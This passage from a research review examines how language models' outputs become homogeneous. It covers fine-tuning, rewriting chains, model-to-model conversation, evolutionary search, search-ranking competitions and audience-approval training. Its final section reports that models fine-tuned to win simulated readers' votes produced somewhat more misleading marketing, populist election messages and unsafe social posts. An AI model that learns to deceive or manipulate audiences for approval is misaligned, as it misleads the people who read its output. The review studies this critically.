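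Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates those habits by training a pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of them taught the model to write metaphors in a standard form but avoided the topics and comparisons the researchers planned to test. The model still showed clear favourites for four of five topics. Adding a single metaphor that used an existing favourite made that comparison dominant, and it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. Adding one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had almost no effect, and 48% of the answers about time still compared it to a river.

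They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a habit but not introduce one. That conclusion is too strong for their own results, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor after seeing it five to seven times. Commercial training sets are far larger than this one and could easily repeat an idea that often.

Pretrained models also converge without further training if the prompt resembles the start of an assistant's answer. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, and 85% of Olmo's compared it to a thief. A plainer prompt produced much more varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. This may be because recent pretraining data already contains many chatbot answers, in which case the convergence would partly come from older models' preference training. Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the pretraining data, so they can't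 rule this out.

Parikh's one-word census supports the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing preferences. When ranking the most common answers in each category, four pretrained models, one from a different family, already put the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that percentage unchanged but raised the favourite's share of answers from 23% to 54%, and DPO raised it only to 58%. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found something similar when models produced random choices. Fine-tuning settled on a distribution that the pretrained model could already produce with the right prompt, and later stages adjusted the probabilities within it.

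Fine-tuning sometimes makes a new answer common. The pretrained Olmo model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word, but the fine-tuned version produced it 14% of the time. DPO then halved this to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so it is hard to predict from the data alone which habits a model will learn.

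### Are newer models less diverse?

The evidence is mixed on whether variety falls over successive generations of models, partly because studies measure different things. One might expect a decline if each generation learns from more preference data and from earlier models' answers.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between different providers' answers within each group. In a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction was the same in all 1,000 reruns, in which they varied the model representing each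 provider.

The larger drop comes from only ten objects. Each model answered once per prompt, so the study measures similarity between models and gives little evidence of how much each one repeats itself. It also represents each whole answer with one embedding. Qiu and colleagues found that different models' answers grew more similar by that kind of measure but less similar when the researchers matched individual sentences. Some of the decline that Patel and colleagues report may therefore reflect a shared style or format.

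Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, first titled *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They tested 27 models from four families, released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as democracy or the Berlin Wall. The researchers split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million factual claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and computed the effective number of distinct claims per topic.

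That number rose over successive releases in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621, but the top 40 results of a Google search had at least 3,110. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Claims were substantially more varied when models were given search results to draw on.

These findings are compatible with the decline in diversity between providers, since each model may state more facts while different companies' models agree more. Stating more facts is also weak evidence that a model relies less on slogans. A newer model may mention more details about the Berlin Wall because it knows more or explains more, and still compare time to a river.

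*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared news text from two generations of models with news that people wrote in two periods. The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than the older ones, while human writing stayed about as varied. This suggests that the change came from the models and not from a general shift in how journalists write, though the study covered only news.

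Parikh followed releases within individual companies and found no consistent trend. Across 58 models from six major lines, newer releases tended to give more conventional answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). When Parikh compared small and large models separately, it weakened further to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional. Claude did too until Opus 4.5 (1.00 bit of surprisal), but some later releases became less conventional again, including Sonnet 5.5 (1.98 bits).

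Part of any apparent trend may come from how companies run their models. In 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. If newer models reason by default more often, their answers could become more conventional without any change in the underlying preferences.

Developers can also reverse the narrowing, intentionally or not. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 3.23 bits, twice the score of the earlier v3-0324, although both came from the same pretrained model. At a temperature of zero the gap shrank, with scores of 2.03 and 1.48, so much of the difference came from how widely v3.2 spread its answers. A company that replaces its slogan model with a newer one therefore can't assume that variety will rise or fall, and should measure it again on its own task.

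## Repeated rewriting and conversation between models

The slogan company's pool can narrow even if the company never retrains its model or picks winners, because a model tends to make the same kinds of changes whenever it rewrites a text. Attributing a loss of variety to judges therefore requires knowing how much would have been lost without them. Researchers have measured this by running models in loops with no retraining and, in most cases, no selection.

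### Rewriting chains

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 steps. Each request contained only the instruction and the latest sentence, so the process is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The starting sentences were the openings of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles.

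A chain's behaviour depends mainly on how the program picks tokens. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, a given sentence almost always leads to the same next sentence. Once a sentence repeats, the sentences that followed it repeat too, and the chain is stuck in a loop. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B kept switching between "begin" and "start".

With sampling, the same sentence can be rewritten in many ways, so most chains take far longer to settle. In the longest test, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each sentence 500 times at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the type of text, chains produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in the first 50 steps and 104 to 163 over all 500. The rate fell from about one new sentence every two steps to one every three to six. In the last 50 steps, 5% to 11% of chains used no more than three different sentences,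 but about 70% were still producing new ones. A sentence counts as new even if only a comma has changed, so these counts are a poor measure of how much the ideas vary.

Higher temperatures generally delay repetition. Longer starting sentences tended to have more variants, presumably because they contain more words to replace. For GPT-4o-mini with sampling, the correlation between length and number of variants was 0.64 for book summaries but only 0.23 for film scripts. Alternating between prompts produced more variants than using one prompt, but some sentences still recurred. Sentences also recurred when two models took turns.

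Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, compared each paraphrase with the one two steps earlier to find near-repeats as well as exact ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity over 15 rounds was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.81 for GPT-4o. The two-step cycle probably arises because a paraphrase has to differ from its source, and the version before the source already does. When the researchers asked for text that differed from both of the last two versions, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

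This experiment did include a form of selection. In each round the model wrote ten candidates, and the program kept the most probable one. When it kept a random candidate instead, the cycles weakened, so some of the repetition came from choosing the most probable rewrite. A judge that favors familiar text might make similar choices.

### Where a rewritten pool ends up

Rewriting reduces the variety of a pool of slogans only if it makes different slogans more alike. A chain of rewrites can repeat itself without doing this. If each of 150 slogans alternated forever between two versions of itself, the pool would stay about as varied as it was.

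Suppose every slogan is about either the future (A) or battery life (B). Each time the model rewrites a slogan, it turns B into A with probability u and A into B with probability v. If p is the share of A, then

p′ = p(1 − v) + (1 − p)u

The share of A settles at u/(u + v), wherever it began. If u is 10% and v is 2%, it settles at 83%. A pool that starts evenly split reaches 74% A after ten rounds and gradually loses variety. A pool that starts as all A falls towards 83% and gains variety. Rewriting moves the pool towards the model's own mix of ideas, which may be narrower or wider than the mix it replaces.

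Real rewriting has far more than two states, but part of this result still holds. Geng and colleagues point out that when two pools go through the same random rewriting process, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions can't increase. The distributions become identical only if the process can eventually lead from both pools to the same texts, which it may not do if the model preserves each slogan's meaning.

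*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a similar result from cognitive science. If each learner in a chain applies Bayes' theorem to examples from the previous one, the chain converges on the learners' prior, meaning the beliefs they held before seeing any examples. Neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so this result is a reason to expect similar behavior from them, but not proof of it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) calls such end points attractors and uses chains of models to look for biases that are hard to see in one rewrite but accumulate over many.

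Stories show some signs of this pattern. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along chains in which contributors planned, drafted, reviewed and revised, with two rounds of revision. Every version went on to the next stage, so there was no selection. The average distance between stories written for the same prompt was 0.19 when GPT-4 Turbo did all the work and 0.53 when people did. Between the draft and the second revision, the distance rose by 0.024 in the model's chains and fell by 0.11 in the human ones.

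The model's stories were therefore very similar from the first draft, and revision didn't make them more similar. Two of its independent chains produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. The small rise in distance between embeddings may not reflect new ideas, because 44% of the model's edits were paraphrases, which can increase that distance without changing the plot. Two revisions are also too few to show where either kind of chain would settle.

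### Conversation between models

Each reply in a conversation depends on the messages before it, so an early phrase can keep influencing what follows. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models talked for 25 turns from each of 50 starting sentences. In 35 of those conversations, they ended up repeating each other's last message.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations. In the standard version, three copies of a model talked with no set topic, goal or reward, and each could use recent messages and a searchable memory of older ones. The study covers ten models, mostly in runs of 200 to 1,000 rounds. Its main results come from 15 runs of 1,000 rounds with five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

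These conversations moved away from their openings, and then the distance levelled off. In the last 500 rounds, their average cosine distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192. Kong and colleagues also computed the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct texts, for samples of ten short passages, and divided it by ten. The result fell from 0.716 in the first third of a conversation to 0.696 in the last third, or from about 7.2 distinct passages to 7.0. The drop is statistically reliable but very small for a collapse.

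A separate analysis, based on word counts instead of embeddings, found a larger change. The effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100.

The models' vocabulary kept growing while their topics narrowed. Because a running total of different words can never fall, Kong and colleagues compared the growth with the number of new words expected from random draws with the same overall word frequencies. In the last 200 rounds, the conversations introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice the expected 0.35. The contrast between vocabulary and meaning was sharper at extreme temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary 36-fold, but the average distance of its text from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and much of the text was gibberish.

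For a human comparison, the researchers had four models discuss six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, then compared 20,000 tokens of each model conversation with 20,000 tokens of Reddit comments on the same question. The Vendi score, this time calculated over 20 passages at a time, was 0.562 of its maximum for people and 0.249 for models, equivalent to about 11 and 5 distinct passages out of 20. Part of this 0.313 gap arises because each Reddit thread had many more contributors than the three model instances in each conversation. Adjusting for this reduces the gap to 0.225, with a wide confidence interval of 0.134 to 0.465.

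Very little of the gap developed during the conversations. Between the first three tenths and the last three tenths of the text, the models' score fell by 0.015 and the Reddit score rose by 0.025. The models' text was already much less varied near the start, as GPT-4 Turbo's stories were in the first draft, and in both cases repetition added little to the gap.

The levelling-off also appeared when one model talked only to itself, and it persisted when three different models talked to each other. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* attributes the collapse it found in group idea generation to the pattern of interaction, but interaction between models can't fully explain a levelling-off that also happens with only one. Kong and colleagues suspect that models reinforce whatever already dominates the conversation. In a small Llama model, they found that some internal components copied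 earlier sequences and made them more likely to recur.

They also tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably restored coherent variety. But most conditions had only three runs per model, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search adds selection to the loop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, used a simple version:

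1. A program scores every candidate in a starting population.
2. It takes the top 20% and draws parents from them, favouring those with higher scores.
3. A language model reads the parents and writes new candidates, ten per generation.
4. The program scores the new candidates, removes duplicates and adds the rest to the pool. If the pool is too large, only the highest-scoring candidates stay.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 30 generations.

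Older evolutionary algorithms create variants by making random changes. When a model writes the variants, the pool may narrow because one kind of candidate scores higher or because the model keeps writing the same kind.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the score to isolate the model's contribution. They had a model change a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and "move forward". To separate structure from detail, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that kept its loops and conditions but replaced specific actions and directions with placeholders.

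They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. The model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 87% of the chains, and the median was about 10. A traditional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143, so the small size of the language was not what limited the model.

The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In 30 repeated chains, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as random changes did. The comparison with random changes is somewhat unfair to the model because many of the instructions asked for small edits, whereas random replacement can alter a large part of a program. The number of skeletons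 also varied greatly between models, from as few as one for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. However, each model ran only once per instruction.

A chain that keeps its original structure hasn't necessarily become more like other chains. If 20 programs with different structures each stayed as they were, the pool would keep all 20 structures. But each round of selection can remove some structures, and a model that makes only small edits won't replace them. This may be why many evolutionary systems include archives or other mechanisms that protect variety.

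Zhang and colleagues studied the full loop, with selection, for 15 models on eight tasks. Every model began a given task with the same population and the same scoring and selection rules, but their searches narrowed by different amounts, so the selection rule alone doesn't determine how much a pool narrows. When planning a route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro concentrated on a small region of possible routes, while Mistral 7B kept producing very different ones. The two had similar scores without evolution, but Gemini's search improved far more.

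Narrowing was often useful in these tasks. The strongest predictor of a good final score was how often a search improved on its previous best, while the average novelty of its candidates had almost no predictive value. Novel candidates helped mainly when the rest of the search stayed concentrated. This makes sense for a problem with one measurable goal, such as finding a short route, but it may not apply when a company wants twenty different slogans. Zhang and colleagues did not run a version without selection, so their results can't show how much each model would have narrowed the pool by itself.

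### Separating the model's habits from the judges' taste

The table combines the two-idea example with the contests from the earlier section on selection, and shows the share of A in a large pool. In each round, judges pick a winner from each random pair of slogans, and the model then rewrites the winners, turning B into A 10% of the time and A into B 2% of the time.

| Round | Random winners, rewritten | Judges prefer A 55% of the time, winners copied | Judges prefer A 55% of the time, winners rewritten | Judges prefer B 55% of the time, winners rewritten |
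|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 73% | 84% | 61% |
| 20 | 81% | 89% | 89% | 65% |
| 45 | 83% | 99% | 90% | 67% |

After ten rounds, the model's habit alone has almost the same effect as the judges' preference alone. Later the two effects differ, because copying eventually fills the pool with A slogans, while rewriting keeps producing a few B slogans. In the last column, the judges prefer slogans about battery life, but two thirds of the pool is still about the future, so a company that looked only at the pool would wrongly conclude that its judges prefer slogans about the future.

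No study covered here compares prose from matching runs with and without judges. The rewriting chains, stories and conversations were all run without them. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) did study prose with selection. Over 25 rounds, participants in a 5-by-5 grid chose stories from their neighbours and elaborated on them, all starting from one story about a man who can't find his key. When every participant was GPT-4o, a word-based measure of diversity fell slightly, by 0.034. When half were people, it rose by 0.098, so selection doesn't always reduce diversity. The experiment had no run with randomly chosen stories, so the fall could have come from GPT-4o's choices or from its tendency to add words like "celestial" and "cosmic".

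The clearest measurement of a model's habits when writing variants comes from programs in a tiny language, where structure is easy to define and count. It may not apply to slogans, which have no agreed structure. Most of the evidence from Zhang and colleagues also comes from routes, equations and programs. Their only prose tasks involved improving written instructions for another model. In another test, they replaced some of a strong model's candidates with those of a model that was worse at small improvements. Scores fell sharply for routes and programs, but less consistently for written instructions.

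The slogan company could measure both effects with four runs from the same starting pool. Two runs would use the judges' winners and two would use random winners. In each pair, the company would rewrite the winners in one run and copy them unchanged in the other. Random winners with plain copying would show how much variety drift removes, and adding rewriting would show the effect of the model's habits. The runs with judges would show how much the judges' taste adds, and whether it reinforces those habits or works against them.

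## Competing for rank in search results

In the earlier examples, one company owned all the slogans and decided which ones to copy. On the web, each author controls one page, and its search ranking determines how many people see it. The lowest-ranked page stays online, but its author can rewrite it to resemble the top-ranked one. If enough authors do this, winning text spreads much as it does in the pairwise contests, although no central judge copies it.

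Suppose the slogan company and four rivals each publish a page about a phone, and all five want to come first when people search for "phone with long battery life". Researchers study this situation with ranking competitions. Each author submits a document for a query, and a system called a ranker puts the documents in order. The authors see the order and one another's documents, but not the ranker's rules or scores, and then edit their own documents for the next round.

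### Why losers copy winners

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) reports the first competition of this kind. Fifty-two students competed over 31 queries for eight rounds, usually five students to a query, with documents of up to 150 words. High ranks improved their course grades. They could copy parts of one another's documents, but an exact duplicate came last.

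The researchers also showed why a loser should move towards the winner. Suppose the five phone pages differ only in how much of their text is about the battery: 20%, 35%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The 50% page wins. The researchers assume that the ranker has one ideal share and that scores fall steadily on either side of it. The ideal must then lie between 35% and 70%, because otherwise the 35% page or the 70% page would have beaten the 50% page.

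An author's regret is the gap between what they gained and what they could have gained if they had known the ranker's rules. Assuming that larger edits take slightly more effort, an author who wants to keep the worst possible regret small should move to the nearest share that could still be ideal. The two lower pages therefore move to just above 35%, the two higher ones move to just below 70%, and the winner does not change. This one round shrinks the range from 70 percentage points to about 35. Real rankers, including the one in the competition, are more complicated, but an author who sees only the rankings may reasonably act as if they were this simple.

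The students' documents changed roughly as the theory predicts. Raifer and colleagues followed documents that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. On measures such as the share of query words they contained, these documents moved towards the winners' values, whether they had started above or below them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it leaves out students who copied the winner and kept losing. A separate test showed that becoming more like the last winner did help in this competition. A classifier predicted which of the previous round's losers would win next, using only changes in wording and similarity to the previous winner. It labelled 87.8% of documents correctly, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every document would lose.

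*Driving the Herd* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2021) provides stronger evidence that authors copy whichever document ranks first, because in some competitions the researchers put a planted document at the top regardless of its score. For the query "barbados", for example, a planted page could cover only the flag or only tourist activities. The other authors' documents shifted towards the planted ones in subject, length and use of query words.

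Goren and Tennenholtz connect this to herding, the economists' term for following other people's earlier choices and disregarding one's own information. A herd can settle on a poor option if the first people to choose were badly informed. In search, a ranker with a slight bias towards short documents could lead many authors to shorten theirs, even if readers would prefer more detail.

Authors can also end up writing about the same thing when they know exactly how the ranker works. Suppose 60% of the people who search want to read about battery life and 40% about charging speed, and the ranker puts the page most likely to be relevant first. If only first place brings visitors, every author does best by writing about battery life, and the other 40% find nothing about charging speed. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat, 2017) proved that ranking purely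 by probability of relevance can serve users worse than a ranking with some randomness. Rewarding variety in the results can also reduce this herding, but *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) found that authors may then keep changing their documents indefinitely.

Most of these competitions involve a single query, so gaining rank in them is probably easier than on the web. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found in *Competitive Retrieval* that it was harder for authors to improve their rank when they competed for several queries at once.

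### Language models as authors

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with language models. Its simulator ran games of 30 rounds for each of 30 queries, with four or five players per game. All the players in a game were copies of one small model, such as Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B, each with a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The prompt included recent documents and rankings, along with instructions to aim for first place while staying close to the player's original document.

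In each round, the researchers measured the similarity of the two least similar documents for each query, mainly using word counts. This similarity rose as the games went on, so even the most different documents became more alike. The top two documents also grew more similar, as did successive winning documents by different players. Gemma's documents were the most alike, and their similarity levelled off soonest.

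For comparison, Mordo and colleagues used a competition in which groups of four students played seven rounds for each of 15 queries. On average, 3.8 of the students' four documents were unique, compared with 3.75 and 3.6 in two Llama competitions. That gap is small, and it could be explained by the model games being more than four times as long or by a difference in the rules, since student competitions have often penalised copying. The students' winning documents started out less alike than the models' but converged faster, so it is unclear how a 30-round student game would have ended.

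The differences between models were much larger. In games with five Gemma players, the number of unique documents fell to about 2.5, so roughly half were copies. Telling Llama players not to copy left more unique documents, but people rated the top-ranked documents slightly lower for quality and relevance.

Changing the ranker had almost no effect on any of these measures. The model mattered most, followed by the prompt. This is consistent with herding, because players who copy whatever ranks first will converge under any ranker. But the model's rewriting habits could also produce this convergence, especially when every player is the same model, and Mordo and colleagues did not run a game with shuffled rankings to check.

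*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained models to win ranking competitions. Five copies of a model competed for each of 450 queries. From one round per query, the researchers took the top document as preferred and the bottom one as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO. The trained model then played 30-round games for 50 new queries against four untrained models. The best version, based on Mistral 8B, won 75% of rounds against untrained copies of itself and 60% against other models, compared with 20% expected by chance. A version trained only on the ranker's ordering of five rewrites of one document won 29% against other models.

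Rivals also caught up quickly with that weaker version, which won 50% of the first rounds but only 22% of the last. Over the same games, people's relevance ratings for one of its untrained rivals rose from 1.83 to 2.80 out of 3, so imitation can improve documents while making them more alike.

Similarity, this time measured with embeddings, also rose over the rounds in these games. A single model trained through competition made larger changes each round, and games with it had more varied documents than games with the weaker version. But as the number of trained models in a game increased from one to five, the documents generally became more alike, with no clear gain in the ranker's scores. Search results might therefore become more varied if only the slogan company used such a model, but the pages would probably converge if all five companies did.

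### Copying features instead of text

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated a different kind of imitation, in which authors copy measurable features of successful documents but never see their text. The simulation starts with existing documents from six domains, using 20 queries per domain and 5 to 10 documents per query. Each round has up to four steps:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, in a different starting order each time, and a program averages the ranks.
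2. **Find the features of winners.** The program measures 25 features of every document, such as its length, number of paragraphs and density of citations. It labels the top 10% of documents as winners and finds the five features that best separate them from the rest. The winners' average on each of these becomes the target.
3. **Rewrite.** GPT-5.4-mini rewrites a random 29% or so of the losing documents towards the targets, with instructions to preserve their facts. Winners stay unchanged.
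4. **Evaluate.** Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Gao and colleagues ran this for 20 rounds with five random seeds. They also checked that rank matters when a model answers a question from the documents and cites its sources. A cited document had outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

The main measure is the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its judged quality. A positive correlation means that documents resembling winners also tend to be judged better. The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.018 to 0.107.

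| Domain | Correlation with quality, start → round 20 | Homogeneity, start → round 20 | Mean quality, start → round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.731 → 0.720 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
| Video Games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 0.334 → 0.348 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 0.406 → 0.419 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 0.513 → 0.517 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.517 → 0.524 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
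| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.626 → 0.628 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

The documents did not get much worse, and in Retail they improved. The correlation probably fell because features such as headings and bold text become a poorer sign of quality once weaker documents have them too. Although the H in CHASE stands for homogenization, homogeneity barely changed, and in Retail it fell slightly.

Two controls help explain these changes. In the no-rewrite control, the ranker kept ranking the same frozen documents, so homogeneity necessarily stayed the same. This control mostly confirms that the measurement is stable. The random-target control, which is more useful, kept the rewriting but replaced the winners' features with randomly chosen targets, much as the slogan company could rewrite random winners to measure its model's tendencies.

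With random targets, the correlation with quality changed by +0.001 in Retail, +0.014 in Debate and −0.036 in News. With the winners' features as targets, it fell by 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104. This suggests most of the decline came from adapting to the ranking rather than from rewriting alone. Homogeneity changed by similarly small amounts in both cases, so competition for rank had no visible effect on it. In Retail, for example, it fell from 0.732 to 0.723 with random targets.

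The correlations are small and noisy, which weakens the comparison. In Debate, the correlation before any rewriting was 0.104 in the main runs, 0.009 in the random-target runs and 0.050 in another test. Rewriting can't explain those differences, and the largest exceeds the decline of 0.065 in the main runs. The random-target runs in Debate also began so close to zero that there was little positive correlation to lose. In News, the correlation was higher at round 15 than at the start. The agreement across domains is more convincing than the result in any one, since all six would fall only once in 64 tries if rises and falls were equally likely.

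### Why homogeneity stayed flat

Documents clearly converged in the student and model competitions but barely converged in CHASE. The most likely reason is that the writers copied different things. In a ranking competition, they can read the winning document and take its sentences or ideas. In CHASE, the rewriting model receives only its own document and targets such as a number of paragraphs. Two phone pages can have the same paragraph count and sentence length while describing different phones.

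The instruction to preserve facts also kept the CHASE documents different from one another. Another model audited 3,472 rewrites and found that 93% had no invented facts and no removed citations or quotations. By contrast, all the players in a *CSP* or *RLRF* game began with the same document, so they had no separate facts to preserve.

Some of the targets in CHASE may have encouraged variety. One of the 25 features measures how much a document differs from others for the same query, and the matching instruction is to make the text differ from typical documents on the topic. Winners also became easier to distinguish from losers by their features in all six domains, so the losers were not simply catching up.

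The number of authors who edit in each round probably matters less. In the competitions, every author could edit in every round, while in CHASE a document that never won would be rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. But a student in a seven-round game has about as many chances to edit, and the students' documents converged. For the same reason, the length of the CHASE run is unlikely to be the main explanation, although more rounds could have produced some convergence.

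The choice of measure explains at most part of the difference. Homogeneity averages over all pairs, so a few copies barely raise it. If ten documents all have pairwise similarities of 0.5 and one author copies the winner, homogeneity rises only to 0.511. But copying on the scale of the Gemma games would raise it noticeably. If three of five such documents were identical, homogeneity would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. Mordo and colleagues also found the same trends in *CSP* with embeddings as with word counts.

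A direct test would be to rerun CHASE and let the rewriting model read the winning documents. Until someone does, the fact that homogeneity stayed flat in CHASE is good evidence only about authors who copy features. If the slogan company's rivals follow general advice to add headings and shorten sentences, their pages may share a format while their content stays varied. Their content is more likely to converge if they study the winning page itself.

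### Rankers that favour model-written text

Human authors face another pressure to converge, because many rankers favour text written by language models. Neural retrievers, which commonly compare embeddings of queries and documents, can rank a model's version of a passage above a human version with the same meaning. Researchers call this source bias. Rankers that count matching words show it less consistently, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

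One proposed explanation for source bias is that retrievers and language models have similar architectures. Another is that retrievers favour predictable text, much as human raters seem to in preference training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the bias to training data in which superficial features of a text happen to predict relevance. A retriever that learns to rely on those features will favour model-written text that has them, even if that text is no more relevant.

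A ranker may also favour edits made by the language model it is built on. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, compared students' edits with language models' edits, using documents from earlier student competitions. They divided each document's change in rank by the largest change possible from its starting position, so 1 would mean that every document rose to first place. BM25, in the last column, ranks documents by matching words.

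| Who edited the document | Gemma as ranker | Llama as ranker | BM25 as ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.117 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| Gemma | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.217 |
| Llama | 0.354 | 0.640 | 0.084 |

Whichever of Gemma and Llama did the ranking, its own edits gained more rank than the other model's. This pattern would be unlikely if one of them were simply the better writer. The gap between models and students is harder to interpret because the students had been writing for other rankers, while the researchers tuned the models' edits to each ranker by choosing the settings that gained the most rank.

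People who write their own pages have a reason to let a model rewrite them, preferably the model that ranks the pages. Nachimovsky and colleagues use their own paper as an example, noting that authors have an incentive to write for language models if reviewers rely on them. One phone company may gain rank by having the model rewrite its page, but if all five companies do it, most of the advantage disappears and every page has the same model's habits of phrasing.

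None of these experiments measured how much variety would be lost this way. CHASE used a ranker and a rewriting model from different companies, so it offers little evidence about what happens when authors write with the same model that ranks their text.

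## Competing for the approval of an audience

The five phone companies could also compete for approval directly, by showing readers pairs of slogans and asking which they prefer. If a company then trains its model on the answers, the readers' taste affects everything the model writes afterwards.

### Training on the majority's choice

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou had models compete for the approval of simulated readers. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

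The training had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same item, with some reasoning before each.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different biographies. Each reader commented on both messages and chose one.
3. The researchers kept the message that most readers chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other.
4. They fine-tuned the model to imitate what they had kept.

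Researchers call this rejection fine-tuning. A second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trains the model to predict all 20 readers' comments. This gives readers in the minority some influence, but the model still learns to write only what the majority chose. It also can't learn which kinds of reader hold which views, because the training objective includes the item and the two messages but not the readers' biographies.

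Trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B then competed for the simulated readers' votes on the test items. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%. GPT-4o judged whether each message was harmful.

| Task and model | Gain (points) | Misleading messages, before → after | Other harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | not measured |
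| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | populism, 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | populism, 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | unsafe encouragement, 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | unsafe encouragement, 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's abstract makes the results seem more dramatic because it pairs gains and harms from different models and methods. For example, it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales increase comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the rise in deceptive marketing comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from one model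 and one method.

Some of the relative increases are also based on very few messages. With text feedback, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, it flagged between 18 and 26 of them, so an increase of four could easily be noise. The increase for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to dismiss as noise.

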